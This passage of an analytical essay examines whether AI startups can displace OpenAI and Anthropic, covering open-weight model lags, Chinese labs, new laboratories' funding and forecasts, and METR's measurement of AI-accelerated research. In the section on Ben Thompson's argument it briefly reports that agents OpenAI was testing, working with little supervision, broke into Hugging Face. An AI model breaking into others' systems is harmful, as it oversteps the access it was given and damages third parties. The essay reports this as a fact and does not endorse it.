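Moonshot, a startup that Yang Zhilin and others founded in Beijing in 2023, took over as the leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. The table shows how many days each model trailed the closed models when its weights became public, as measured by Raschka.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, established | July 2024 | 71 |
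| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, financed by a hedge fund | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, startup | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, startup | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, established | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which tracks models on one scale over time. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot and can buy Nvidia's best, yet Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi. Ergo may not have been Amazon's main effort, because the company can also sell Claude.

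A lag of three months can still leave a large gap in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's October index, with the widest gaps in scientific research and difficult academic questions. Open-weight models had been only three points behind on the previous version of the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag of open models at about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Raschka finds similar lags in different data. He also points out that closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

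China's established firms have had mixed results. Alibaba, which runs online shops and the country's largest cloud business, has been a strong competitor since it began releasing its Qwen models in 2023. In August 2026, its Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3% on a test of customer service in banking, slightly ahead of Grok 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis. Alibaba benefits from giving models away because developers who adopt Qwen often need to rent computers to run it.

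Baidu, China's leading search company, did worse despite starting earlier. It had bid against Google for AlexNet's inventors in 2012, and in March 2023 it became the first large Chinese company to show a rival to ChatGPT. Its founder, Robin Li, insisted in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. Ten months later, after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would release its own model's weights. By Stanford's count, Baidu built one notable model in 2025, while Alibaba built 11. Baidu's advertising revenue fell by 18% in the third quarter of that year as AI answers spread through its search results.

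Baidu and Alibaba fit Arrow's reasoning, since Baidu had search profits to lose and was slower. However, the two companies also differ in size, cloud business and much else, so this one comparison is weak evidence. Moonshot and Alibaba were not fully separate competitors, because by March 2024 Alibaba had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, reportedly in part with cloud credits. Amazon and Google later supplied Anthropic in a similar way.

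Some of the Chinese companies' progress may have come from their American rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs.

### What the comparisons can and cannot settle

Money and computing power largely explain which companies can compete. Every company near the top of the rankings in late 2026 owned or rented computing power worth billions of dollars. Money also helped companies recover after falling well behind. Meta and xAI both returned to the leading group within about a year, while Inflection and Adept, which had less money, stopped competing.

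Differences in resources explain much less about how rich companies rank against each other. Meta had plenty of chips when Llama 4 disappointed, and xAI had plenty when Grok fell behind. Both then improved quickly after replacing many of their people, although Meta also doubled its spending, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of new staff and new chips.

Today's link between compute and leadership also exists partly because investors and suppliers back whichever laboratory is already doing well. When Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022, it had raised roughly $700 million in its whole history, while Alphabet invested $31 billion in that year alone. Anthropic signed its largest compute contracts only after many customers had begun to pay for Claude.

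The sample is also too small to show that startups have an advantage. Suppose seven American companies had enough compute to compete: Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the established firms, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the startups. If all seven had equal chances, startups would take the top two places one time in seven by luck alone.

The seven companies' results are also not independent of one another, because people have moved between them. Musk helped to found OpenAI before he started xAI, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta recruited several of its new laboratory's leading researchers from OpenAI. The startups' success may owe more to this one group of people than to their being startups.

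## Can newer startups displace OpenAI and Anthropic?

Researchers are still leaving the leading AI companies to start their own, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the companies that these researchers leave and then have to beat. Neither makes large, steady profits yet, but each had at least $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 that a newcomer could take.

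Investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 newer AI laboratories since 2024, according to a count by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital reported in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Most of these laboratories have no revenue. Leonis compares valuing them to auctioning the researchers who leave large companies, since investors have little else to price.

### Six laboratories founded since 2024

The table covers six of the best-funded laboratories. Most of the figures come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an article by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

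| Laboratory | Founder | Started | Money raised | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | June 2024 | About $8 billion | A method unlike today's language models, with no products along the way |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, formerly of DeepMind | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Open-weight language models |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Models and tools to sell to businesses early |
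| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | Systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | "World models", which learn how the physical world behaves |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | AI that runs research experiments by itself |

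Ilya Sutskever's startup is the best-funded attempt to find a different method. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he thinks that making today's models larger brings diminishing returns, and that they generalise poorly, doing very well on particular tasks but failing when the setting changes. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company in July 2026, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). The company had no product or revenue, but it said its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much compute within a year.

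Dean started Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. According to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), by December it had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 "improvement loops", in which AI agents work on the company's own models and software. Google lost four of its best-known engineers, but Alphabet is among the startup's investors and so has a stake in what they build, much as Microsoft has in OpenAI.

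The two laboratories that have released language models are well behind. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, ranked thirteenth on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out. Reflection's first model, released in October 2026, scored 30 when the fifth-best model scored 54.

### How long could it take them?

FutureSearch forecast when each laboratory would first have a frontier model, defined as one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index. If a laboratory is secretive and doesn't release its models, as with Safe Superintelligence, press reports and independent experts would have to establish that its model was of that standard. Each range in the table runs from the date by which FutureSearch gives the laboratory a 10% chance of having a frontier model to the date by which it gives a 90% chance. "Never" means that FutureSearch sees at least a 10% chance that the laboratory will never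 have one.

| Laboratory | Median date | Range | Expected compute at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 |
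| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 |

OpenAI, by comparison, is building towards about ten gigawatts.

Reaching the top five is harder because one company can hold several places. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all five, so neither Meta nor xAI would have qualified that month. But a laboratory needs to get there only once, which is much easier than displacing the leaders.

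These dates look late compared with recent history. The medians fall about 7 to 13 years after each laboratory started, whereas xAI topped Artificial Analysis' index two years after Elon Musk founded it. But xAI is a selective example, because it survived and Inflection and Adept did not. Competing has also become more expensive. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would have paid for less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026.

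The forecasts give Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines each about a 10% chance of having produced a frontier model by July 2028, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher. It would be about 27% if their chances were independent. A slowdown in today's method, for example, would change the odds for all three, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

FutureSearch has a stake in the argument because it co-wrote the timeline forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. It expects superhuman AI in about 2031. Four of its six medians fall after that year, and the other two fall in it. Nobody can say much about how a startup would fare in 2038 if superhuman AI had already existed for seven years, so the later dates mainly reflect a belief that the newcomers will be too late to matter.

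### Does AI that does research protect the leaders?

That belief depends on a feedback effect. A lab with a better model can use it to write code, run experiments and find improvements, and so build an even better model sooner. A lab with more compute can also run more copies of the model and test more of the ideas they produce.

The best measurement of this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up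 to AI.

The estimate depends on which models are compared. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons METR gave for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

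Faster progress widens a leader's advantage even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a startup matches the leader's results six months later. If the leader's model gains one point a month on some test, the gap is six points. If the leader speeds up to two points a month, the gap that customers see between the two models grows to 12 points.

However, METR studied only Anthropic. The feedback also protects a leader only if AI helps the leader more than it helps challengers, and startups can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT too. The leaders' advantage is limited to their unreleased models, their secret know-how, and the compute to use both on a large scale. Anthropic evidently values the know-how, since it said the redactions covered information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

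Compute may be the largest of these advantages. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because their experiments still need chips. Suppose, as a simplification, that research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. AI that makes researchers 1.6 times as productive then raises output by only 26%. A startup with as many researchers as a leader but a tenth of the compute would need researchers ten times as productive to keep up.

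Dean says that Discovery Loop's staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but gives no measurements. At ten times the productivity, its 43 people would do the work of 430. The leaders employ thousands, though many of them are not researchers.

### A better method, or a cheaper one

A new method could reduce the value of the assets that protect the leaders. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If the laboratory succeeded dramatically, owning huge numbers of chips would matter less. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon for the capacity it has booked, even if it no longer needed that capacity.

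The leaders could also copy the method and run it on more chips. A startup would have to keep it secret long enough to build its own lead, which is hard when researchers change jobs so often. OpenAI's secrecy about its first reasoning models kept it ahead of DeepSeek for only about four months. Sutskever's company has released almost nothing, but Nvidia obtained unusual access to its research before investing, according to 余. The startup's request for ten times the compute also suggests that a new method may need many chips once it works.

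Falling costs also help newcomers catch up. Five months after Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, DeepSeek matched it with about an eleventh of the chip-hours. A startup can therefore reach last year's frontier for much less than the leaders paid. That alone does not let it pass them, because the leaders' costs fall too, and they can spend the savings on better models.

Cheap imitations could still take the market if customers stopped paying extra for the best model, the opening Christensen described for disruptive products. Customers were still paying extra in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was growing fast although its top model was the most expensive to run. But a leading firm's best customers are usually the last to find a cheaper product good enough.

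### Would established firms use AI too cautiously?

In *Autonomy and Innovation* (Stratechery, August 2026), Ben Thompson expects startups to win in the long run for a different reason. He starts with computer security. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An attacker loses nothing when an automated attack fails, so it can leave its agents to work alone. A defender that lets agents repair its software can at best keep that software working, and a faulty repair can break it. Defenders therefore keep a person in charge of every change, and that person cannot keep up with the attackers.

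Thompson thinks established companies treat AI in general the way the defenders do, and startups treat it the way the attackers do. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent working alone makes changes worth 10 each but gets one in 20 wrong. A mistake costs an established company 400, because it has customers to lose, and a startup only 10. If a person checks every change, the agent gets only one in 200 wrong but works at half the speed. The table gives the average gain over the time an unchecked agent takes to make one change.

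| | Agent works alone | A person checks every change |
|---|---|---|
| Established company | −10.5 | 4 |
| Startup | 9 | 5 |

Both firms choose sensibly, and the startup moves more than twice as fast. Thompson calls AI sustaining as long as established companies use it this carefully, because it helps them do what they already do. He expects it to become disruptive once startups build whole businesses around agents that work unsupervised.

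The established companies he describes are those that adopt AI, such as makers of business software, not the laboratories that develop it. His argument applies to OpenAI and Anthropic only if they have become as cautious as their customers. They have more to lose from a mistake than they did in 2022, but OpenAI was letting agents work with little supervision when those agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic held back its first chatbot while it was a small startup, so a company's size does not determine how cautious it will be.

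Thompson's prediction could also come true without hurting either laboratory. A startup that runs on agents may well buy its models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Thompson quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who admitted that AI had disrupted software businesses more slowly than he expected because people keep buying from the same companies. The same habit would protect OpenAI from newer laboratories.

### What each side has to assume

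Anyone who expects OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead has to assume that the present method will keep improving, with AI doing more of the research, that the models and compute they keep to themselves are worth more than what a challenger can rent, and that their money will last. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter in 2026, and its investors could lose patience before the feedback effect makes it unbeatable. How soon that might happen is in dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses a simple extrapolation of METR's figures to suggest that in less than a year AI may be able to improve itself without human researchers.

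For a small laboratory to displace the leaders with a new method, the method must exist, the laboratory must find it before companies running far more experiments do, and it must get enough chips to use the method before the leaders figure it out. Slower progress at the leaders would give the laboratory more time.

Investors in these laboratories can make money from a small chance of a very large success, so they need not be betting that today's models will stop improving, contrary to FutureSearch's conclusion. Discovery Loop planned to raise money at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to 新浪科技. An investor paying that price would break even on average with a one-in-150 chance of the company becoming worth as much as Anthropic was at its listing, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares sold to later investors. Investors can also profit if a large company buys the laboratory.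 Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggested in 2025 that this might happen to laboratories that run short of resources. Nvidia has a further motive, since its investment moved Safe Superintelligence away from Google's chips and towards Nvidia's.

A newcomer might not need a new method. Anthropic started five years after OpenAI, built the same kind of model, and had higher revenue by 2026. A company trying to repeat this in 2026 would need far more than the roughly $700 million Anthropic had raised when it trained its first Claude model.
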